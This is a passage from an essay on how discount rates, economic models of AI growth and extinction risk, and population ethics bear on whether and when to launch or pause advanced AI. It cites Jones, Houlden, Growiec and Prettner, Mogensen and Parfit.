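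That floor matters more the longer humanity lasts. Suppose the weight falls by 1.5% a year until it reaches 1/500, after about 417 years, and then stays there. If humanity lasts 10,000 years, the whole future counts for about 86 years of present life, compared with 67 years without the floor. If it lasts a billion years, the future counts for about two million years. Mogensen accepts that his view could still require us to make great sacrifices for large distant populations.

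Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, goes further and defends what he calls *Robust Temporalism*, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He starts from a case in which a person in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should save the 5,000, which requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year.

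The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd thinks people can consistently hold that two deaths are equally bad and that we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick suspected that merely asking for such a number suggests to people that they ought to discount.

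Lloyd argues that nearness in time matters because people who live at almost the same time can affect nearly all the same events, while someone who lives seventy years later can do nothing about the years in between. He argues that sharing this burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. He admits that he has no general definition of how much two people's burdens overlap, and that an infinite future makes one hard to give, because seventy unshared years are then a negligible part of the whole. Mogensen considered a similar bond, between people who live through the same period of history, and judged it very weak.

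Lloyd also thinks the weight given to future lives must level off above zero, since otherwise there would be a date beyond which saving one person today mattered more than saving a billion people. With such a floor, preferences can reverse over time. At the 1.5% rate and a floor of 1/500, saving 150 people in 550 years beats saving 100 people in 500 years, because both groups get the same minimum weight. After 490 years, saving the 100 looks better. Mogensen sees no contradiction, because the people deciding by then will be different and will have their own children to care about. Still, a generation that signs an AI treaty for the sake of distant descendants can expect a later one to want to break it.

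Lloyd uses the same figure of 1/500 in an argument against giving priority to the distant future. About $3,500 given to a malaria charity saves one life. On the lowest published cost estimate, the same sum spent on preventing extinction by engineered diseases adds an expected 500 future lives. If a distant person counts for clearly less than 1/500 as much as a person alive now, the malaria charity is the better choice. A different cost estimate could change the answer, and the comparison applies only partly to AI. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people now alive and their children. We are as close to them as to anyone, and neither defence gives much reason to discount their deaths.

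In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek combine several considerations, including equality and special duties, to argue that concern for future wellbeing should fall over time.

### The rates that governments use

HM Treasury's 3.5% discount rate is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% for γg (γ of 1 and growth of 2%). If the 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The Treasury's allowance is broader than that, including natural disasters and the tendency of public projects to do badly when the economy does. The Treasury lowers the rate over time because the future values of its components are uncertain.

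| Years from now | Ordinary costs and benefits | Health and life |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% |

At these rates, a pound of benefits in 125 years counts for less than 3 pence today, and a year of life counts for 21% of a year. One year of life in each of the 125 years adds up to about 60 years of life today. Since 2018 the Treasury has limited present-value calculations to 125 years, so any later loss counts for nothing. For projects longer than 50 years, analysts must also show the result without pure time preference. Stern had concluded in his review that impatience could not justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones.

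These rules may change. The Treasury commissioned an independent review from two economists, and Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lower rates of 3.0%, then 2.5%, then 2.25%. They would keep pure time preference at 0.5% and drop the extra test that excludes it. Analysts would instead show undiscounted costs and benefits for each period so that officials can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, an explicit analysis of people's welfare would replace the standard rate. These recommendations are not Treasury policy.

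The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers the discount rate, whereas the risk of extinction raises it because no one would be left to benefit. After a severe disaster the survivors are poorer, so an extra pound helps them more. Freeman and Groom therefore want the Treasury to allow an exceptional rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75%, when officials can persuade it that a project would help most in such times, as preparing for pandemics might.

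The United States has moved towards higher rates. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to assess new regulations, adopted a default rate of 2%. Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards* welcomed the greater weight this gave future generations. OMB withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. That version has agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. The Environmental Protection Agency has dropped the 2% rate from one of its tools, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A benefit of $100 a century from now counts for $14 at 2%, $5 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%.

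Other American rates serve narrower purposes. The government used 3.25% for planning water projects in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation (2026). OMB also publishes yearly rates based on government borrowing costs, such as 4.1% for 30 years before adjusting for inflation, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) does not apply them to regulations or public investment. For grants that help communities prepare for disasters, the rate is back at 7%, according to a slide by the contractor Michael Baker International (2026). At that rate, protection against a flood in fifty years counts for about 3% of its value. At the standard rates that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, it would count for about a quarter.

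Some economists try to infer ρ from market interest rates by assuming that governments invest until the return equals their own r. But the same interest rate is consistent with different values of ρ, depending on γ. If the rate is 4% and growth is 2%, ρ is 2% at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 2. Kelleher adds that the method can reveal at best what countries have valued, not what they ought to value.

### How much risk a delay must remove

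For a given ρ, we can work out how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose everyone's wellbeing is 1 a year now and k a year forever after an advanced AI is launched successfully. A launch today has a chance p of causing extinction, which we value at zero. Waiting d years lowers that chance by Δp.

A wellbeing of 1 a year for ever has a discounted value of 1/ρ. Launching now is therefore worth

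(1 − p) × k/ρ

Waiting brings d years at the present level, followed by a safer launch that counts for less because it comes later:

(1 − e^(−ρd))/ρ + e^(−ρd) × (1 − p + Δp) × k/ρ

If we multiply both values by ρ × e^(ρd), collect the terms and divide by k, waiting turns out to be better when

Δp > (e^(ρd) − 1) × (1 − p − 1/k)

The first factor is roughly the yearly discount times the length of the wait. The second measures how much better a launch is than staying at the present level forever. For a five-year wait and a launch risk of 10%, the table shows how many percentage points of risk the wait must remove.

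| ρ | k = 7/6 (income gains only) | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 3% | 0.69 | 6.5 | 12.9 |

The figure 7/6 comes from the γ = 2 curve, on which higher income can raise the value of a year of life from 6 units to at most 7. To reach k = 2, AI would have to double the value of a year, probably through much better health. At k = 10 and ρ = 3%, a five-year pause would do more harm than good even if it removed all the risk.

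The same rule gives the longest wait worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk. At k = 2, that is 25 years if ρ is 0.1%, two and a half years if it is 1%, and ten months if it is 3%. With income gains only, the figures are 210, 21 and 7 years.

A discount rate of one in a billion per year reproduces Bostrom's result that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a wait of 10 million years, if the launch risk is 1% and k is very large. At that rate, an endless future has the same total weight as a billion undiscounted years, the span Bostrom's figure is based on. His conclusion therefore requires a discount rate many thousands of times lower than any in the table, and that rate has to include any extinction risk that nobody can remove. For someone with no pure time preference who expects Thorstad's 20% risk per century to last forever, the effective rate is about 0.22% a year.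 At k = 2, the five-year wait then has to cut risk by about 0.45 percentage points to be worthwhile.

If p is greater than 1 − 1/k, the second factor is negative, and waiting is better even if it removes no risk. This threshold is 50% for k = 2 and about 14% for k = 7/6. It doesn't depend on ρ, so in this model impatience affects when to launch but not whether a launch is worth its risk.

The rule assumes that the population stays constant, that extinction has a value of zero and that there are no other dangers during the wait. On the total view, population growth of 0.5% a year takes 0.5 points off the discount rate, because more people are alive to enjoy each later year. With ρ at 1% and k at 2, this cuts the risk that a five-year wait must remove from 2.1 points to 1.0. If AI systems outlived us and had lives as good as ours are now, extinction would be a smaller loss, and the wait would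 have to remove 4.6 points instead of 2.1. If people also face a separate danger of 0.2% a year that a successful launch would end, the wait prolongs that danger and has to remove 3.0 points.

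## Weighing extra income and longer lives against extinction

The rule for waiting took as given how much better life becomes after a successful launch, which depends on how much richer AI makes people and how much longer they live. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; later version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) models both gains and calculates how large a risk of extinction they would justify.

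### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, a planner who wants to maximize total wellbeing can switch on an AI that makes income grow at a rate g. Each year the AI runs, there is a chance h that it kills everyone. If humanity survives until the planner switches the AI off, income stays at the level it has reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so the planner only has to choose how many years' worth of AI to use.

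One more year of AI raises income by g in every later year, but it also brings a chance h of losing all those years. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of income and calls it v. The extra year is worth the risk as long as h × v is less than g, so the planner stops when

v = g / h

In this model, neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects how long people would run the AI. Every future year is better if the gamble succeeds and lost if it fails, so a longer or more crowded future raises the potential gain and the potential loss in the same proportion. People would therefore make the same choice whether they care a great deal about later generations or hardly at all.

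For an average American today, v is about 6. A life valued at $10 million with forty years left is worth about $250,000 a year, roughly six times average annual consumption of around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises at a rate that depends on the curvature γ. If c is income as a multiple of today's average, v is 6 + ln c at γ = 1 and 7c − 1 at γ = 2.

With growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. At γ = 1, v reaches 10 once income has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. At γ = 2, it does so once income has risen 57%.

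| Curvature | Income when the planner stops | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. The planner refuses AI at any hazard above one-sixth of the growth rate, which is about 1.7% a year when AI brings 10% growth. If AI raised growth only to 4.5%, within the range that Moll and Imas think reasonable, the threshold would be 0.75%, and the planner would refuse even the 1% hazard. Jones says he made up both hazard figures to illustrate the trade-off.

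An AI that is a good gamble for a poor person can be a bad one for a rich person. At γ = 2, someone on half the average income values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own income, and would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone on ten times the average income values it at 69 years of income and would accept only 0.14%. If growth continues, later generations will be rich, and at this γ they would accept far less risk than the people deciding now.

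### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, the planner faces one choice. Launching the AI brings a one-off risk p that everyone dies immediately, and if people survive, it permanently raises growth and may also lower the death rate. At γ = 2, where a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, the value of the future is

7/R − 1/(R + g)

R is the rate of pure time preference (ρ) minus the population growth rate. The value of the future is what it would be worth if everyone were limitlessly rich, minus a shortfall because they are not. The shortfall shrinks faster when incomes grow faster.

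Jones sets R at 2%. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year, so the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325 units for each person now alive. With 10% growth, it is worth 350 − 8.3 ≈ 341.7. Launching the AI is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 341.7 exceeds 325, which requires an extinction risk p below 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise the value only to 350 and the acceptable risk only to 7.1%.

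Jones then supposes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
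| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, longer lives account for nearly all of the acceptable risk. Fewer deaths lower R from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted future from the equivalent of 50 years of life for each person now alive to 67. That increase of a third would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got richer. Jones explains that deaths from disease and from AI are "in the same units."

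His planner therefore regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their instinct would lead to lower cutoffs. The equivalence depends on his assumption that births are a fixed percentage of the population, so that if a tenth of the population died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller.

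### When the future counts for more

Jones gives more weight to later generations by lowering R from 2% to 0.55%, and assumes that AI brings infinite income. If AI does not also lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as R does. At a lower R, the future lost to extinction counts for much more, while the benefit of AI is mostly that people become rich sooner than they would have anyway.

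With longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. At γ = 3, where extra income loses its value even faster, it is also 91%.

The reason is that births stay at a fixed percentage of the population, so if the annual death rate falls by half a percentage point, the population grows half a point faster for ever. That lowers R from 0.55% to 0.05% and raises the value of the discounted future from the equivalent of 182 years of present life to 2,000. Half of this value arrives more than about 1,400 years from now, when there would be a thousand times as many people as without AI, or 8 trillion if the population would otherwise have stayed at 8 billion.

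Jones denies that the result depends on endless population growth. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. If lifespans double, the population and total wellbeing eventually double too, so a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50%. But longer lives still add people in this example, because twice as many are alive at any time.

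We can test the result by limiting how many people are alive at once. The table shows the highest acceptable risk if AI halves the death rate, using Jones's formulas at γ = 2 with infinite income. We assume that the population would stay constant without AI, so R without AI equals ρ.

| What happens to the population | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% | ρ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births fall with deaths, so it stays the same | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
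| It grows by 0.5% a year until it has doubled | 28% | 42% | 49% |
| It grows by 0.5% a year for ever | 30% | 91% | Anything below 100% |

If the population can't grow, caring more about the future makes the planner more careful, and longer lives make no difference to the acceptable risk. If lifespans double, half as many people are born each year, so the total number of years lived stays the same, which is neither better nor worse on the total view. People now alive would disagree, since they would be the ones living longer.

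The result therefore depends on whether as many people would be born if lives were longer. If the planet can support only a certain number of people at once, fewer may be born. But if low fertility is what limits the future, as in the projection by Geruso and Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will be born, doubling the length of each life would double the total number of years lived, much as in Jones's example. A planner who counted every year equally might then accept a nearly 50% risk of extinction. Few people who care about later generations would accept that risk, which is a reason to doubt either the total view or the use of expected value for a gamble of this size.

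### If the alternative is to wait

Jones compares launching AI now with never launching it, and he assumes that medicine improves only through AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate in fifty years anyway, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 and 10% growth falls from 29% to about 20%.

Even if the risk is well below the cutoff, it may be worth postponing the launch of AI. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and his cutoffs apply only after that. If an AI carries a one-off risk of 10%, brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, and R is 2%, launching it now is much better than never launching it. But waiting five years is better still if the delay lowers the risk below about 7.6%, which means safety researchers would have to remove roughly a quarter of the risk in that time.

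Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a commentary on Jones's paper, changed the first model so that income grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In the case where Jones's planner would run the AI longest, 37 years at a curvature just above 1, the time fell to 15 years. At γ = 1 the new stopping rule is

v + 0.02/ρ = (g − 0.02) / h

The right-hand side is smaller because it counts only the growth that AI adds. The extra term on the left is the value of the future growth that extinction would destroy. With 10% growth and a hazard of 1%, the right-hand side is 8. If ρ is 5%, the planner stops the AI after 16 years, when v reaches 7.6. If ρ is 1%, the left-hand side is already 8 at the start, so the planner never runs the AI. Once the economy can grow without AI, the discount rate no longer cancels out, and giving more weight to later generations shortens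 the time for which a dangerous AI is worth running.

Houlden then considered a pause that improves safety. He assumed that AI would bring 30% growth with a hazard of 1% a year, and that a six-month pause would lower the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause's effect on the discounted value of the future ranged from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%.

Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that each year of pause cut the hazard by a further 10% or 20%. He first found that long pauses, of 5 years in one case and 13 in another, were worthwhile when the curvature was close to 1, and that no pause was worthwhile at higher curvatures. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly stopped at the best choice among nearby ones instead of the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed.

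A long pause can be worthwhile when γ = 2. If ρ is 1% and the hazard falls by 10% for each year of pause, a planner who doesn't pause runs the AI for only about thirteen months before the danger outweighs the gain. The best pause lasts about 24 years. By then the hazard is below 0.1% a year, so the planner can run the AI for more than seven years, and the total gain from AI is about seven times as large as without a pause. Waiting loses little because at γ = 2 people can get most of the benefit of income without AI.

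All of this depends on safety improving every year for decades, which Houlden thought a pause alone was unlikely to achieve.

### Almost no risk at all

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter verdict than Jones. AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI causes human extinction. The paper compares a world in which people stay in control and income grows by 1.75% a year with one in which a superhuman AI takes over and raises growth to between 5% and 40%. In the takeover scenario, everyone dies at once if the AI's goals conflict with human wellbeing.

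At γ = 1, with 10% growth under AI and a discount rate ρ of 1%, the planner would accept a 40% chance of immediate extinction. This falls to 13% if ρ is 5% and rises to 68% if ρ is 0.2%. Here caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk even if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because with logarithmic utility the gap between fast and slow growth keeps adding wellbeing for ever. At γ = 2, with ρ at 1%, the acceptable risk is about one in 170,000.

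Jones's model gives a tolerance of about 5% at the same curvature, and the difference comes mostly from the starting value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure income as a multiple of the level at which life would be worth nothing, and their results fit a starting income of about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of income, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For a person who earns $47,000, each year of life would be worth more than $2 billion. Growiec and Prettner's near-zero tolerance therefore follows from a value of life far above what people's choices or government policy imply, and Jones's figure is more believable for γ = 2.

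Another of their calculations shows more clearly what later generations could lose. It assumes that AI brings 10% growth but is certain to kill everyone on a known date. At γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the planner would choose the AI if that date were more than 145 years away. With ρ at 5%, 47 years would be enough. People who live before the date get all the benefit, and everyone who would have been born after it never exists. At γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, the date would have to be at least 1,200 years away. With no discounting, the planner would reject the AI however distant the date, because an endless future is worth more than any finite one.

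Growiec and Prettner point out that the people who decide may not share the preferences of those who bear the risk. The heads of leading AI companies got where they are by taking gambles that paid off, so they are probably less averse to risk than most people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a set of slides for a talk, Jones wondered whether the same is true of entrepreneurs. With the figures in his first model, a founder whose curvature is 1 would run the AI for 40 years, while most of the people exposed to it might want it turned off after five.

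### Paying to lower the risk

All the cutoffs take the risk as fixed, though people can spend money to reduce it. Jones's 2025 paper on such spending begins with the Covid pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in 2020, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that high.

In his model, AI brings a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on later generations, the best policy is for people now alive to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years to protect their own lives. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

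These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran ten million simulations with a wide range of values. The average best share was 8.1% of output. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, but in 33% it was zero. To a good approximation, spending nothing is best when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, and willingness to pay is the value of the lives at stake, in years of output. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The case for a large budget therefore depends on how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good evidence on that.

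Jones then added one future generation, as numerous as people now alive, and valued each of its members' lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. The best share to spend in the main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the proportion of simulations in which spending was pointless fell from 33% to 15%. So in about half of the cases where people would not pay to protect only themselves, including one more generation made the spending worthwhile.

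In his slides, Jones called a budget of $100 billion, a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify. He also asked whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Losing the AI bet

Slowing AI down could also wipe out much of what investors have put into it. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) tells a listener worried about the American economy's dependence on AI that people should get "a little more comfortable" with losing that investment, which equals only a year or two of economic growth. He would count both the possible gains from AI and the possible harm from a disaster in quadrillions of dollars or more.

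His comparison holds in units of wellbeing. Two years of growth is about 4% of a year's income, and at γ = 2, losing that much for one year lowers wellbeing by about 0.04 units per person. A 1% chance of extinction lowers expected wellbeing by 2.1 units even when ρ is 3%, about fifty times as much. People now alive would bear the investment loss, and shareholders in AI companies would bear most of it.

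But investors' losses are only a small part of what is lost in a slowdown. Wolfers rebuts one common argument for hurrying, that too much money is already at stake, and does not settle the larger trade-off.

Wolfers also expects that an unregulated market would give most of the gains to the few people who own whatever stays scarce. That would reduce the benefit in Jones's calculation, which assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If most of the extra income went to people who already earn ten times the average, then at γ = 2 each dollar would add only a hundredth as much wellbeing as it would for someone on an average income, and the risk worth taking would be well below 4.9%.

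## Who bears a cost when the choice decides who is born

Jones's planner counts a person who is never born as a loss, just like a person who dies. But if an AI killed everyone next year, the victims would be the people alive at the time, and nobody would be born later to be worse off. People who say that future generations will suffer for a mistake with AI seem to mean that somebody in those generations will end up worse off, which is literally false in the case of extinction.

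*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides philosophers' views on how bad human extinction would be into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad for another reason, such as the loss of all later lives. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, though they can still object to a violent end. Bostrom's version of the missed-danger claim is a further-loss view.

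If AI caused a catastrophe that left survivors, such as a collapse lasting centuries or permanent rule by a few people, later generations would live with the results. Slowed progress also leaves people poorer and sicker than they might have been. But it is harder than it seems to say that either outcome harms future generations, because the choices that lead to it also affect who is born.

### The non-identity problem

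Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Large policies change whom people marry and when they have children, so they also change who is born. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thought that a century or two after a community chose such a policy, none of its members would have existed under the alternative.

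His main example is a community that must choose between conserving its natural resources (Conservation) and using them up (Depletion). Under Depletion, people live slightly better for two centuries, but for many centuries afterwards they live much worse than people would have lived under Conservation. In the version he calls Lesser Depletion, the later people are still much better off than we are, while in Greater Depletion they live only about as well as we do.

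Depletion seems plainly wrong, but it is hard to say whom it harms. The people who live in the poorer centuries would never have existed if the community had chosen Conservation. Their lives are worth living, so Depletion is not worse for them than Conservation would have been. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

A long slowdown in AI resembles Lesser Depletion. Suppose a woman born in 2200 complains that a pause in the 2020s left her with half the income she might have had. Without the pause, people would have taken different jobs, moved to different cities and had children at different times, and she would almost certainly not exist. A survivable catastrophe is like Greater Depletion or worse, but the same reply applies. The survivors' descendants owe their existence to the catastrophe, so as long as their lives are worth living, the decision that caused it was not worse for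 them. Parfit (1983) drew the same conclusion about risky energy policies.

The problem does not cover every case. A choice can leave people who are already alive worse off than they would otherwise have been. It can do the same to later people if it has no effect on who they are, as when someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. Some lives may also be so bad that the people living them would be better off dead. If an AI or a tyrant kept people in constant torment, they would have a complaint against whoever caused them to exist, even though they would not otherwise have lived.

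Who bears a cost depends heavily on how soon it arrives. If γ is 2, most of the loss from a five-year standstill comes within a century, and about half of it falls on people already alive. If γ is 1, nearly everyone who bears the loss exists only because of the standstill or its consequences.

### Comparing whoever lives later

The person-affecting intuition is that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Because choices of this kind decide who is born, the intuition seems to imply that in making them we can "do no wrong", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* puts it. Some philosophers accept that there is no objection to Depletion. Parfit thought this very implausible and took the case as proof that something can be bad without being bad for anyone.

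He proposed comparing the people who live in one outcome with the people who live in the other, whether or not they are the same people. Under his *Same Number Quality Claim*, if two outcomes would contain equally many people, the one in which people have worse lives is worse. The pause was not worse for the woman born in 2200, but by this claim the world would have been better if somebody richer had lived in her place. The earlier tables of losses from slower growth, which kept the population constant, rely on this principle or a stronger one.

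Parfit also asked whether the objection to Depletion is weaker because Depletion has no victims. He imagined a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would test women during pregnancy and treat a condition that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The other would test women before pregnancy for a condition that causes the same disability but goes away by itself within two months, and doctors would advise those who have it to wait. Each programme would lead to 1,000 more healthy children a year, but the first would cure particular children, while the second would change which children are born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and called the view that identity makes no moral difference the *No-Difference View*. On this view, both claims about AI and future generations keep their full strength in every case where people live later.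 Only the case of extinction remains unsettled, because the Same Number Quality Claim does not apply when the choice changes how many people will ever live.

Parfit kept looking for a principle that would also cover choices that change how many people will exist. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017), he suggested one that counts both the total benefit and how much each person receives, giving more weight to large benefits to individuals than to tiny benefits spread over a vast population.

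### Better, but perhaps not required

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that it is better if later people have better lives, but doubts that we have a duty to bring this about. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, with an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Most people think she ought to wait.

Mogensen points out that Hiroko could permissibly have a blind child if her only alternative were having no child, and could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were having a sighted one. It is then hard to explain why she may not have the blind child when she could have a sighted one instead. But permissions do not always combine in this way, so the argument is not a proof. For example, you may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great personal risk, and you may play video games instead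 of taking that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Mogensen therefore claims only that people who think Hiroko must wait owe us an explanation.

Mogensen argues that the vast number of later people does not turn a mild preference into a duty. On this argument, if Hiroko may make her choice once, she may make it repeatedly, and enough repetitions would add up to any amount of value. The step from one choice to many is open to doubt, because someone may permissibly skip one donation to charity, but it is less clear that they may skip every donation for life.

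Mogensen's argument counts more strongly against the claim about slowed progress than against the one about survivable catastrophe. We feel that Hiroko must wait largely because the child she would have now would have a disability. Few people think that a woman who could have an ordinary child now must wait to have one with exceptionally sharp senses. Later generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so faster progress would mostly replace well-off people with people who are even better off. Mogensen finds a duty least convincing in such cases. A collapse would replace well-off people with people in misery, which is closer to Hiroko's case. However, he doubts that any standard of normality matters that much morally, so he does not rest his view on this difference.

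Floris (2026) argues that if distant future people do not have the same moral status as us, the far future cannot be the most important consideration in everything we do, but protecting it can still be one of our main priorities.

### Imposing a danger or withholding a gain

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them. On this view, missing a danger seems worse than raising a false alarm, because going ahead with AI imposes a risk on later people, while holding back only leaves them without a gain.

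Parfit's discussion of rights supports part of this. He temporarily assumed that the same people would be born whatever we did. In Lesser Depletion, later people are much better off than we are, and on any plausible theory of rights they have no right to be richer still. The only objection to our choice would be that we gave up a chance to do them a great deal of good. In Greater Depletion, they have fewer opportunities than some generations before and after them, and might have a right to an equal share. By the same reasoning, rich descendants would have a weaker complaint about slow growth than survivors of a collapse would have about the collapse.

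Whether slowing AI harms people or only fails to benefit them can depend on who slows it. A company that delays its own AI withholds a benefit, but a government that bans AI stops others from providing one, and a patient who dies because of the ban could reasonably say that the government harmed her. The difference between harming and not benefiting therefore doesn't always favour caution.

When a choice decides who is born, it is hard to say that either option harms later people or denies them anything. One could still argue that it is wrong to bring people into existence with rights that nobody can fulfil. Parfit answered with the example of a man whose mother was 14 when he was born. After a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, the man wrote an angry letter to *The Times* saying that his life was well worth living. Parfit agreed with the politician, because the mother could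 have given a better start to a child born later, but he thought the man could waive any right he had to a better start. People born after Greater Depletion might also waive their rights. Since some might not, Parfit allowed that their rights provide some objection to Greater Depletion, but he found no such objection to Lesser Depletion.

Much of the contrast remains on the No-Difference View because the survivors of a collapse would be poor. If γ is 2, halving the income of people at today's average lowers the value of a year of life from 6 units to 5. Halving the income of people fifty times as rich lowers it from 6.98 to 6.96, which is a fiftieth of the loss.

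### Compensation between generations

Parfit argued that people have no right to a share of any particular resource. If we used one up but invented something that gave our successors the same opportunities, they would have nothing to complain about. A society that gives up some AI progress could likewise make up for it with better schools, more capital or a more stable climate.

A five-year standstill leaves income about 9% lower at every later date than it would otherwise have been. If the economy grows at 2% and investments earn 4%, a fund that fully compensated descendants forever would have to start with nearly five years of today's total income. Descendants who will be rich anyway have only a weak claim to that much, and a smaller transfer to the poorest of them would do more good.

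Later generations can also compensate people now alive. If people today give up early benefits from AI to protect later generations, they could borrow more or invest less, and so consume more at their successors' expense. But no payment can compensate a patient who dies before a cure arrives.

Compensation is usually meant to restore people to the position they would otherwise have been in. It can't do this for people who owe their existence to the choice, because they would otherwise never have existed. It can still raise the quality of life of whoever is alive at the time, which is all that the Same Number Quality Claim requires.

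### What an additional life is worth

When a choice changes how many people will ever live, as extinction does, we need a view about the worth of additional lives. Greaves surveys the candidate views in *Population axiology* and finds that each faces a serious objection.

On the *total view*, an additional life adds its own wellbeing to the value of the world. Extinction is then usually the worst outcome by far, because it removes every good life that would have followed. The best-known objection is Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*. On the total view, a world of a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with one unit of lifetime wellbeing each, is better than a world of ten billion people with 80 units each. The larger population has a trillion units in total, and the smaller has 800 billion. The view can also imply that people must make enormous sacrifices. Thornley's *A Fission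 Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives an example in which everyone now alive could raise the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ good lives by making their own lives barely worth living. On the total view, they would have to do this even if the chance rose by less than one in a million. Jones's tolerance for risk when AI lengthens lives also depends on counting the extra people who would be alive.

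On the *average view*, the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing among all the people who ever live, so adding people improves the world only if it raises the average. Good future lives probably would raise it, because most people in the past were poor. Greaves and Ord note in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that extinction could therefore be bad on this view too. But the benefit of adding future people is limited. If past lives averaged 30 units of wellbeing and all future lives had 60, no number of future people could bring the average above 60.

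The *Sadistic Conclusion* is a serious problem for the average view. Suppose a million people have 100 units of welfare each. Adding a thousand people with 50 units each lowers the average to about 99.95, while adding ten people who suffer at −100 lowers it only to about 99.998. The average view therefore implies that adding the ten people in misery is better than adding the thousand with good lives.

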